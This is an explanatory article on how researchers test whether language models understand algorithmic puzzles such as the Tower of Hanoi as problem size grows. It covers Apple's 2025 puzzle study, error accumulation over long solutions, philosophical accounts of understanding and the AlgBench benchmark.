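# Testing whether language models understand algorithmic tasks as complexity grows

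## The 2025 puzzle study and the terms needed to follow it

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Researchers often test these models on algorithmic tasks, which are problems with exact rules and a known procedure that solves every case. Examples include long multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. These tasks are useful for testing because researchers can make them longer without changing the rules, such as by adding a disk to the Tower of Hanoi, and can check any answer with a short program.

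Models usually solve the small versions of the puzzle and fail the large ones. If a model succeeds with 5 disks and fails with 10, the score alone doesn't show why it failed or whether it understands the puzzle. The model may never have had the general procedure and only reproduced short solutions from its training text. It may have the procedure but make occasional mistakes, in which case 10 disks offer 33 times as many chances for a mistake, because the solution takes 1,023 moves instead of 31. Or it may have stopped early because the answer was so long.

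*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, made the question famous. It reported that the accuracy of leading models at the time fell from high to zero as four puzzles grew larger. Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper that November, partly in answer to critics. The models they tested are now old, but researchers still use the method. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, by Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), applied it to nine puzzles, and *LEAD* (2026), a paper on keeping models accurate over long tasks, uses two of Apple's four puzzles.

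### Tokens, samples and reasoning models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The choice is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token. The Apple study used 1.0, which means the software drew tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. The model can therefore solve a puzzle on one run and fail the same puzzle on the next, so a tester has to run it many times and count the correct answers.

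Every run also has an output limit, the largest number of tokens the model may write before the software cuts it off. Both the solution, which can be long, and everything the model writes while working it out count toward this limit.

In 2022, researchers found that language models answered simple logic and maths problems better when prompted to work step by step, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts. From 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, companies trained models to do this without being asked. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers call these steps a reasoning trace. The trace reads like someone thinking aloud, but whether it records how the model reaches its answer is disputed. A New York University group found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable trace.

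### Two puzzles and how they grow

The Tower of Hanoi is a task, and each particular problem within it, such as the one with 8 disks, is an instance. The problem size, written N, is the number a tester increases to make the instances harder, which here is the number of disks.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and N disks of different sizes. The disks start stacked on the first peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, taking only the top disk of a stack and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

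The standard procedure for moving N disks first moves the N − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Moving the smaller disks is the same puzzle with one fewer disk, so the procedure repeats until only one disk is left. If M(N) is the number of moves, then M(1) = 1 and M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1. That gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, or 2^N − 1. No shorter solution is possible, because the largest disk cannot reach the target peg until all the others are on the spare peg, and they must then move again to get back on top of it.

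Checker Jumping uses a row of 2N + 1 cells, with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and one empty cell between them. The two colours have to change places. Red checkers move only right and blue ones only left. A checker may slide into the empty cell next to it, or jump over exactly one checker of the other colour into the empty cell.

The length of the solution follows from the rules. Each checker has to travel N + 1 cells, which makes 2N(N + 1) cells in all. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes N² jumps of two cells each. The checkers cover the remaining 2N(N + 1) − 2N² = 2N cells by sliding one cell at a time. The total is N² + 2N moves, or (N + 1)² − 1, which is 3 moves with one checker of each colour, 24 with four and 120 with ten. Since no checker can move backwards, every correct solution has exactly this length, whereas a Hanoi player can make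 unnecessary moves and still finish.

The other two puzzles matter less for now. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The first version of the paper included some River Crossing sizes that have no solution. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a specified arrangement, moving one block at a time and only from the top of a stack.

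Shojaee and colleagues measure complexity by N and plot accuracy against it. In an appendix, they also plot accuracy against compositional depth, the number of moves an instance needs. Depth grows with N at different rates in different puzzles. In Blocks World, the growth is roughly linear. In Checker Jumping it is quadratic, so going from 5 checkers of each colour to 10 raises the number of moves from 35 to 120. In the Tower of Hanoi it is exponential, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and five extra disks multiply it by more than thirty.

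A problem can also be hard without having a long answer, as some NP-hard problems are. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as N² or N³. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for one would yield a fast method for all of NP. Nobody has found such a method. Boolean satisfiability, one of the nine tasks that Utsho and colleagues use, is a standard example. The task is to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. With 30 variables the answer is only 30 values long, but there are about a billion candidates, and every known method can require an enormous search on some formulas. The Tower of Hanoi has a long answer but requires no search. With 10 disks the answer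 takes 1,023 moves, and the procedure supplies each of them directly. People use "complexity" for both kinds of difficulty, which causes a good deal of the confusion in this literature.

### How Apple ran the tests

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles rather than maths exams partly because of contamination. Published exam questions may already be in a model's training text, so a right answer may come from memory. Unlike exam questions, the puzzles can also be made slightly harder without changing anything else. The puzzles help less with contamination, and the team acknowledges that standard solutions to them probably appear in the training data too.

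The team tested most of the models in pairs, with and without reasoning. They ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet both with and without a reasoning trace. They also used two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, a reasoning model, and V3, its counterpart without reasoning. They included OpenAI's o3-mini only for its final scores, because its trace was not open to inspection. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

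Each prompt gave the rules, a small worked example and the required format. For Hanoi, the format was a list of triples, each naming the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. The prompt also required the model to write out the complete list of moves for any solution it considered while reasoning, which takes more tokens as N grows.

A program then extracted the move list from the answer and passed it to a simulator, which played the moves one by one. For Hanoi, the simulator checked that the pegs existed, that the source peg held a disk, that the named disk was on top, and that it would not land on a smaller one. Then it compared the final position with the goal. Extra legal moves were not penalized. One illegal move failed the whole solution, so a model that wrote 254 correct moves and one illegal move for 8 disks scored the same as a model that wrote nothing.

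Simulators also need checking. The one that Utsho and colleagues print for Checker Jumping tests only whether the jumped cell contains a checker, so it would accept a jump over a checker of the same colour, which their rules forbid. A reader could not find this small error from the accuracy figures alone.

The Apple team took 25 samples from each model at each size. That is enough to distinguish a model that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails, but too few to measure success rates in between precisely. Each sample changes the score by 4 percentage points, and a score of 0 out of 25 is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 11 percent. The team also filtered the samples to keep only answers in the requested format. That may explain why R1's score with 8 disks is 18.2 percent, which is impossible with 25 samples. Anyone repeating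 the study should report how many answers the filter removed, because a model that stops following the format halfway through a long list has arguably failed too.

### The three regimes and Apple's conclusion

Shojaee and colleagues gave the two versions of a model equal amounts of computation, because a reasoning model writes far more tokens per attempt and comparing single attempts would favour it. Under this comparison, they found three regimes.

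The standard models did better than the reasoning models at low complexity, but the reasoning models did better at medium complexity. At high complexity, the accuracy of both fell to zero or close to it, which the researchers call a "complete accuracy collapse". A model's threshold on a puzzle is the puzzle size beyond which its accuracy is near zero.

On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect at 5 disks. The reasoning models began to fail at 7 and 8 disks, where the shortest solutions take 127 and 255 moves, and R1's accuracy had fallen to zero by 9 disks.

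"The Illusion of Thinking" includes a trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet solving a simple two-disk puzzle. The model finds the correct three moves almost at once, then goes back over the same solution six times. The paper treats this as overthinking, and much of it clearly is. But part of the re-checking concerns the prompt's description of the goal, which appears in garbled form in the trace, and a careful person might have checked that twice as well.

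Based on the models' failures at the largest puzzle sizes, "The Illusion of Thinking" concludes that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Two other results contributed to this conclusion. The models did no better when the prompt supplied the algorithm, and they wrote shorter traces on the hardest sizes although plenty of their token limit remained. The paper hedges with "may" and concedes that the puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning, but its conclusion still goes well beyond accuracy curves on four puzzles. The curves establish that particular models, with a particular prompt and answer format, stopped producing perfect move lists beyond a certain size. Calling the barriers "fundamental" and the reasoning "generalizable" extends the claim to other models and other tasks, which requires a separate argument.

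Researchers still disagree about how much of the result holds. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the failures came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. In the same article, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University said he thinks the Apple study exposed a real limit on how many steps a model can follow. He thinks newer models raise that limit, mostly without learning the algorithm. Utsho and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro and still found thresholds where accuracy often dropped by more than half. Those models came before GPT-5.5, so this finding and Bubeck's statement can both be true.

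### What a small error rate does to a long answer

Some fall in accuracy on longer solutions is expected whether or not a model understands the task. If a solution has T steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the probability that all T are right is p^T. The per-step error rate is 1 − p.

A model that gets 99 moves in 100 right will solve the 5-disk puzzle nearly three times out of four, because it needs 31 correct moves in a row and 0.99^31 is about 0.73. With 10 disks it needs 1,023 correct moves, and 0.99^1023 is about 0.00003, so it would almost certainly never solve the puzzle in a study with 25 samples. The model follows the same procedure and has the same error rate per move at both sizes.

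| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution if p = 0.99 | Chance if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the rule to estimate the longest task a model can finish. If s is the desired success rate, that task is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps long. For an even chance of success, a model with p = 0.99 can manage about 69 steps, and a model with p = 0.999 about 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the longest feasible task about ten times longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, each added disk roughly doubles the number of steps, so the same improvement raises the threshold by only about three disks, and progress looks slow on a chart with the number of disks on the horizontal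 axis.

The p^T rule also means that a model can collapse abruptly even when it applies the right procedure throughout. In the table above, a model that does this but slips once in a hundred moves goes from a 73 percent chance of solving the puzzle to 8 percent when three disks are added. Utsho and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a model with genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually as problems grow, while a model that matches patterns would collapse abruptly. That hypothesis would class this model as a pattern matcher, although they also give the p^T rule and note that it leads to a sharp collapse on Hanoi.

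The rule assumes that p stays the same at every step, that one mistake does not make another more likely, and that the model never notices and corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions in their calculation, then test real models against them. They gave each model a dictionary that listed common five-letter words with a number for each, fed it the words one at a time, and asked for the running total. Because the task needs no planning or outside knowledge, it tests execution, which means carrying out a known procedure step by step, separately from finding the procedure. Qwen3-32B, a standard-sized open model run without reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first step, but its accuracy fell below 50 percent within 15 turns.

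The model's accuracy on single steps also fell as the run went on, so p was not constant. This was partly because the text grew longer and partly because of the model's own earlier errors. When the team planted wrong totals in earlier turns, later answers got worse. Reasoning models did not show this second effect, and they lasted far longer. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single answer, which exceeds the 2,047 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 11 disks. Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, completed 432. Adding numbers is a different task from moving disks, and p has to be measured separately for each, but the comparison makes it hard to treat a few hundred steps as a natural limit.

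Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models in the Apple study failed in execution, because they started on the right plan and kept to it for many moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this conclusion. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's language models. In the paper's Hanoi test, the model had to give a set number of opening moves for a 10-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels shuffled so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves rose, in a pattern consistent with a build-up of small random errors.

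The rule fits some models well, but that does not establish why the models Apple tested failed. It describes a model that keeps going until it makes a wrong move, and in many of the failures the model gave up instead. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks to six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and used a panel of language models to classify the failures. In 73 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures, and 66 percent of R1's, the model had abandoned the puzzle after writing that it was too long or too complex to finish. For the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 11 percent. The classification depends on the model stating its reason explicitly, so the true shares could be higher. A model that stops has made no wrong move, so p^T does not describe its failure. Apple's own data on where the first wrong moves occur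 are also hard to reconcile with a constant p.

### What to examine in a study of this kind

The score at 10 disks therefore depends on choices that the tester made before the model wrote a word. Anyone running such a study has to make these choices, and anyone judging one has to find out how the authors made them:

- What does "understanding" mean here, and which result would count against it? The Apple team wanted to assess the models' "ability to understand problems" and scored complete lists of moves.
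- What makes one instance harder than another: the size, the number of moves, or the amount of search? Does every instance have a solution?
- If the study compares puzzles, is there any common scale on which 24 checker moves and 24 disk moves are equally hard?
- Would the model do as well if the same problem came in unfamiliar words or symbols?
- What does the model have to hand in? It could be every move, only the next move, or a program that prints the moves, and the output limit may rule some of these out.
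- How many samples stand behind each point on the curve, and does accuracy fall faster than p^T would make it fall anyway?
- Did the model try and go wrong, or did it give up? If it gave up, was its estimate of the difficulty any good?
- Does the conclusion stay with the models, sizes and puzzles in the test, and if it goes further, what carries it there?

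## Stating what "understanding" would mean

Shojaee and colleagues say they aim to assess whether models can understand problems, explore solutions and carry out logical steps. Their simulator produces a single result covering all three.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976, quoted in Quanta Magazine. He said researchers would name the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then mislead people, themselves included, about what it did. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see if they could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding. The same exercise works on a puzzle study. Without the word "understand", the claim that a model does not understand the Tower of Hanoi has to become more definite, and there are at least six candidates for what it could mean.

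| Sense | The model understands the task if | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the tested sizes | it answers correctly at the sizes in the study | Run it many times at each size |
| Success at every size | it would answer correctly at any size, up to limits of memory and length | Fix the limits in advance, then keep raising the size |
| Success on isomorphs | it does equally well when the same problem comes in other words or symbols | Rewrite the instances and compare scores |
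| Agreement between stating and applying | it can state the procedure, and its moves follow what it stated | Ask for the procedure, then for moves |
| Internal mechanism | something inside it tracks the structure of the puzzle and drives its answers | Find that internal state, alter it, and see whether the answers change to match |
| Systematic understanding | it derives answers from an internal model of the puzzle, without memorising them | Try new cases, and check whether what it stores grows with the number of cases |

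### The older debate

Researchers debated whether machines can understand long before they tested reasoning models on puzzles. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys that debate, which was mostly about language. One side pointed to benchmarks on which models equalled or beat people. The other replied that a model trained on text learns the form of language without the meaning, so it can use the word "tickle" without ever having been tickled. In a 2022 poll of 480 language-processing researchers, 51 percent said a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49 percent said it could not.

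Mitchell and Krakauer's best example for a tester is BERT, an early language model that came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. Another group then noticed that certain words in the answer options, such as "not", helped to predict which option was right. When the group rewrote the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing. Researchers call relying on such clues shortcut learning. Mitchell and Krakauer conclude that a test that works for people may fail for machines, because a model can pick up correlations that people taking the test never notice. They leave open the harder question of whether it would still make sense to call a huge store of correlations a shortcut if it ever did everything that human understanding does.

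Algorithmic tasks avoid part of this dispute. The Tower of Hanoi has no content beyond its rules, so nobody has to settle whether a model knows what a wooden disk feels like. Shortcuts are still a problem, since a model may have seen the 3-disk solution hundreds of times and could repeat it from memory.

### Right answers, and over what range

On one view, understanding a subject just means answering questions about it well. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) make this view precise in *Understanding Understanding*. They note that understanding is always of something, such as arithmetic or magnetism, so the tester first fixes a scope, which is a set of questions and a probability for each. Every answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and they call an answer that scores 0 "ridiculous". A system understands the scope if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and its chance of giving a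 ridiculous answer stays below a tiny threshold.

They choose the threshold by asking how long a test the system should get through without a ridiculous answer. If r is the chance of a ridiculous answer to any one question, and the system should get through 100 questions without one 95 percent of the time, then (1 − r)^100 must be at least 0.95. So r can be at most about 0.0005, or one answer in 2,000.

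The choice of scope alone can decide whether a model counts as understanding a task. Suppose a model always solves the Tower of Hanoi with up to 7 disks and never with more. If the scope is 1 to 7 disks, with each size equally likely, the model passes with an average of 1.0. If the scope is 1 to 12 disks, its average is 7/12, or 0.58, and it fails. A paper that doesn't state its scope can go from "fails at these sizes" to "does not understand the puzzle" without the reader noticing.

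The scoring rule matters as much. Under Apple's all-or-nothing rule, every wrong list scores 0, so every failure is a ridiculous answer in this sense, and a model would need to fail less than once in 2,000 attempts, which is far stricter than a passing grade of 0.7. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also let the tester give points for "I don't know", which matters for the models that gave up on long Hanoi puzzles. A model that explains the recursive procedure instead of writing out 4,095 moves has arguably given a sensible answer, but Apple's rule gives it 0, the same score as gibberish.

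Strict thresholds also take many answers to check. Showing with 95 percent confidence that ridiculous answers are rarer than one in 2,000 takes about 6,000 answers, none of them ridiculous, and the Apple team had 25 per size. Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose asking for explanations to save effort, since a good explanation covers many similar questions at once. For example, one correct statement of the recursive procedure covers every size of Hanoi. But this saves effort only if the model acts on its own explanation.

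No finite set of runs can prove that a solver succeeds at every size, and literally no one does. A person making one move per second would need twelve days to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The definition therefore needs its clause about limits of memory and length, and the tester has to put a number on those limits before seeing the results. Otherwise, any failure could be blamed on them.

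Leyton-Brown and Shoham also include natural rephrasings of a question in its scope, so that a system can't pass by fitting one particular wording. This is why we test on isomorphs, and BERT's collapse shows what a tester can miss without them.

### Stating a procedure and using it

People who can explain a procedure can usually follow it, which is why teachers ask for explanations. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) asks whether language models that can explain a procedure can usually follow it too.

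Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people misunderstand concepts in few and regular ways, so a handful of well-chosen questions can rule out every misunderstanding. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write every haiku wrong in the same way. They call such a set of questions a keystone. Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. A set S is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S agrees with it everywhere, and S contains no more questions than it needs. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it agrees with f* on all of S but differs from it somewhere else. Exams made for people are valid tests of models if models misunderstand things in the ways that people do, but may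 not be otherwise.

Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. The models were then tested on using the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40 percent of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. When asked whether something was an example, their failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, so a little over a quarter of their answers were wrong. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

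A separate check measured whether models agree with themselves. Each model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later judged it without being told where it came from. On the same 0-to-1 scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64, close to guessing, and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.04, close to perfect consistency. Yet R1 was among the worst at the editing task, with a failure rate of 0.52, so a model can be consistent and still be wrong.

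These results need care in a study of algorithms, because none of the 32 concepts is an algorithmic task and the models date from early 2025 or before. Mancoridis and colleagues address the worry that people might fail the same questions by giving examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, but these are weaker evidence than a measured human score. The formal definition is also strict. A single wrong answer makes f different from f*, so someone who explains the Tower of Hanoi perfectly but gets one of 255 moves wrong doesn't count as understanding it.

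The idea still transfers well. A tester can ask a model for the Hanoi procedure and then, in separate prompts, for the next move from a few hundred different positions. Each answer is short, so length can't explain the mistakes. The Apple team ran a similar experiment, but they gave the model the algorithm instead of asking for it, and the model still had to write the whole list of moves.

### Looking inside the model

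A table of full solutions to the Tower of Hanoi for every size from 1 disk to 12 would hold 8,178 moves and get a perfect score at every size in the Apple study. Hardly anyone would say the table understands the puzzle. The philosopher Ned Block made the same point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up stored replies.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham would deal with the table by widening the scope to include 13 disks, where it fails. They think looking inside a system adds nothing once all its behaviour fits. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think the interesting evidence is inside the system. They distinguish three levels of understanding. At the lowest, a model has an internal representation of a concept. Above that, it connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. At the top, it replaces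 memorised facts with a compact mechanism that generates them.

Their main example for the lowest level comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, where researchers found a pattern of internal activity tied to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appeared for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its strongest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers raised the activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This intervention is the most important evidence, because without it the activity might have been a by-product that played no part in producing the answer.

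In a comparable Hanoi test, the tester would look for activity inside the model that records which peg each disk is on, change it to place disk 3 on another peg, and check whether the model's next move becomes the right one for the altered position. Even if it did, that mechanism might not be the one producing move 40. Beckmann and Queloz stress that crude rules of thumb exist alongside more sophisticated mechanisms in the same model. Most testers can't run such an experiment. The Apple team, for example, mostly used its models over the internet and lists the lack of access to their internals as a limitation.

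Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers a deliberately thin account that combines internal structure with successful prediction. In this account, a system systematically understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target; the model tracks the property without memorising it; stable links connect the model's terms to the things they stand for; and the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately. For Hanoi, the property could be the correct next move, and the links would connect internal states to disks and pegs.

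Freeborn uses description lengths to define "without memorising" precisely. Let L(D) be the length of the data written out, L(H) the length of a hypothesis H about the data, and L(D | H) the length of what H leaves unexplained. H captures a pattern only if L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D). With the 8,178 moves as data, the recursive procedure takes a few lines and leaves almost nothing unexplained, while the lookup table is as long as the data. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the table but does not lengthen the procedure.

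Freeborn points out that compression isn't enough, because shortcuts compress too. BERT's reliance on "not" was very compact. The pattern also has to hold in new cases from the same source. Understanding in Freeborn's sense comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe could predict Mars's position from his tables, Kepler could derive it from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, adds that the standard depends on the setting, so a child's account of why the Earth orbits the Sun passes in a classroom but fails in an astrophysics seminar.

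Freeborn thinks that neural networks often understand in this sense, but in a fractured way, with skill spread over pieces that each work locally. He treats language models separately, because one has to ask whether they understand language before asking what they learn from it about the world. Applying his account to a chatbot solving the Tower of Hanoi goes further than he does.

These distinctions clarify the dispute in Quanta Magazine between Sébastien Bubeck and Subbarao Kambhampati. Bubeck was talking about success, while Kambhampati, who doubts that newer models are mostly learning the algorithm, was talking about mechanism. Both could be right, because a model can score higher without having learned the algorithm. Companies keep the inner workings of their newest models secret, so outsiders can't inspect them to settle the question.

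### Competence and performance

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what a speaker knows of a language (competence) from what the speaker says on a particular occasion (performance). People can know the grammar of their language and still lose track of long sentences or make slips of the tongue. Similarly, a model might have learned the Tower of Hanoi procedure and still make mistakes in a list of 255 moves.

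An appeal to performance can excuse any failure. A defender of the lookup table could say that the table understands 13 disks but ran out of rows. So anyone making this appeal has to name what got in the way, and it should be something the tester can change.

Shojaee and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the failures. One was lack of room in the output. They report that the first error typically came long before the output limit, at around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with 10 disks. Another was bad luck in the random choice of tokens. They ran R1 at a temperature of zero, and it still collapsed at 8 disks. This rules out unlucky draws but not slips, because the most likely token can also be wrong.

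Giving the models the algorithm didn't help either, which the team counts as further evidence that they are limited in following logical steps. It may be, but it also suggests that the models didn't fail because they lacked the procedure, and someone defending their competence would say the same.

An excuse for a model's failures should also fit the pattern of its errors. Suppose the excuse is that the model slips at random about once in 40 moves. It would then finish the 31 moves for 5 disks only 46 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at 5 disks, so a steady slip rate of that size can't explain its failures. A defender could say that slips become more common in longer puzzles, but that new claim would need its own evidence.

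Understanding also requires some success. Leyton-Brown and Shoham allow rare lapses, because we allow them in people, but they deny that someone could understand a subject and be unable to answer any question about it. A person who can't do a single addition doesn't understand arithmetic. A tester who discounts failures as slips should also discount successes that memory could explain, such as the standard solution to the 3-disk Tower of Hanoi.

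The distinction may not matter much to someone who just needs the right moves. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call it reasoning.

### The Chinese room and the use of tools

Critics of the Apple study asked why the models couldn't use tools, for instance by writing and running a program. Shojaee and colleagues reply that tool use is separate from genuine understanding, and they illustrate this with the Chinese room argument, which is a poor choice for their purpose.

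The argument comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols. He follows the rules to match their shapes and passes back other symbols. Without his knowing it, the symbols he receives are questions about a story and the ones he returns are answers. With practice his answers become as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates this narrow conclusion from a broader one, that human minds are not computer-like systems.

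A common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook and does all the work in his head. The man is then the whole system, but he still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. Defenders reply that his head might then contain two systems, one of which does understand. Searle finds this absurd, but he mostly appeals to the reader's intuition that it is.

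Searle's argument doesn't separate working by hand from working with tools. The man in the room executes a long procedure by hand, without a calculator and, in the memorised version, without even a pencil. He is therefore in the position of a model that writes out all 1,023 moves itself, as the Apple test requires. If Searle is right, a perfect score on that test would show no understanding either, because any program that produced it would only be manipulating symbols. If he is wrong, his argument gives no reason to mark down tool use.

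Searle says the man in his room understands the rules, which are in English, as well as any other native speaker does. The man doesn't know what the Chinese means, and it is hard to say what the equivalent gap would be in the Tower of Hanoi.

The Apple team has better arguments than this one. It compares a model using tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already has the answers and wants to see whether the student can integrate. The comparison holds for software someone else wrote, but it is weaker when the student writes the software, because writing a correct solver requires stating the method. The team replies that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model may recall one. This is a serious point, but it also applies to published move lists. The team accepts that testing with tools is informative when the program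 isn't already known.

Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out steps in sequence could be expected to write complex code. That question is now largely settled. Quanta Magazine reports that AI agents have transformed software engineering since autumn 2025, although Kambhampati partly credits the ordinary software that guides and checks them.

### AlgBench

*AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines to what extent reasoning models understand algorithms. Experienced competitive programmers wrote over 3,000 new problems for it, covering 27 algorithms. Each problem comes in three levels of difficulty and calls for exactly one algorithm, so a failure points to a particular gap. The team tested 25 models, the newest from December 2025.

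| Kind of algorithm | Example | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | Recursion | 92% | 89% | 82% |
| Ordered data | Binary search | 88% | 83% | 74% |
| Graphs | Network flow | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| Local optimisation | Greedy choice | 69% | 63% | 56% |
| Global optimisation | Dynamic programming | 49% | 43% | 38% |
| Guided search | A* | 49% | 30% | 53% |

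Every model had trouble with dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining the best answers to smaller, overlapping ones. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 18 percent on the version for tree-shaped data. Recursion, the method behind the standard Hanoi solution, was among the easiest, and the two models scored 93 and 91 percent on it.

Despite the subtitle, these scores measure success at the tested sizes. Sun and colleagues compare final answers with the correct ones, so a model that reaches the right answer by another method still passes. Because the prompt names the algorithm, the scores don't show whether a model would have chosen it. The scoring is also generous, since a problem counts as solved if any of several attempts is right. With five attempts, a model that succeeds on one attempt in five would pass 67 percent of the time.

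The differences between rows are also hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rigorously compare the difficulty of the categories, so a low score on dynamic programming might mean that those problems were harder. Answers had to fit within 32,000 tokens. The settings also include "greedy decoding" at a temperature of 0.6, which is contradictory because greedy decoding always takes the most likely token.

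Sun and colleagues' analysis of wrong answers is better evidence about understanding than the scores are. In many failures on global optimisation, the model set up a correct algorithm, wrote something like "wait, maybe there is a better solution", and abandoned it. These failures show a gap between stating a procedure and applying it. Sun and colleagues blame training that rewards solved problems without teaching the ideas behind an algorithm. This is plausible, but they compare existing models and don't test the explanation by training a model on those ideas.

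### A correct program and a wrong move

Suppose a model writes a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi. When it is asked to list the 255 moves for 8 disks itself, its first 39 moves match the standard solution, but move 40 is illegal. Does it understand the puzzle?

Luck doesn't explain the 39 good moves. At most three of the six possible pairs of starting and destination pegs are legal at any point, so random choices would produce 39 legal moves in a row less than once in 500 billion tries. But the model could have partly memorized them. The first 31 moves of the standard solution shift the top five disks to the middle peg, which is the 5-disk solution with the middle and third pegs swapped. Move 32 shifts the sixth disk, and then the five smaller disks move from the middle peg to the third. An error at move 40 falls early in that second transfer, where the model has to reuse the procedure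 from a different starting peg. If errors cluster there over many runs, the model may have learned the 5-disk list better than the rule, whereas scattered errors would more likely be slips.

Judged by success at the tested sizes, the model fails at 8 disks if most of its runs end this way, unless the study accepts a program as the answer. Judged by success at every size, the result also depends on whether a program counts, because the program is right for any number of disks and the handwritten list isn't. The limits clause excuses the list only if someone can name a limit that takes effect after 39 moves, and the list is still far short of the output limit at that point. The model can't yet be judged on isomorphs because nobody has changed the wording of the task.

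The model directly fails the test of whether it applies what it states. Mancoridis and colleagues would need only the one wrong move to conclude that it doesn't understand. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would want to know how often the failure happens, and would give little weight to a lapse on one run in a thousand.

We can't tell from the transcript whether there is an internal mechanism. A researcher with access to the model could check whether it was still tracking the disks' positions correctly just before move 40. If it was, the error came from choosing or writing the move; otherwise, the model had lost track of the puzzle.

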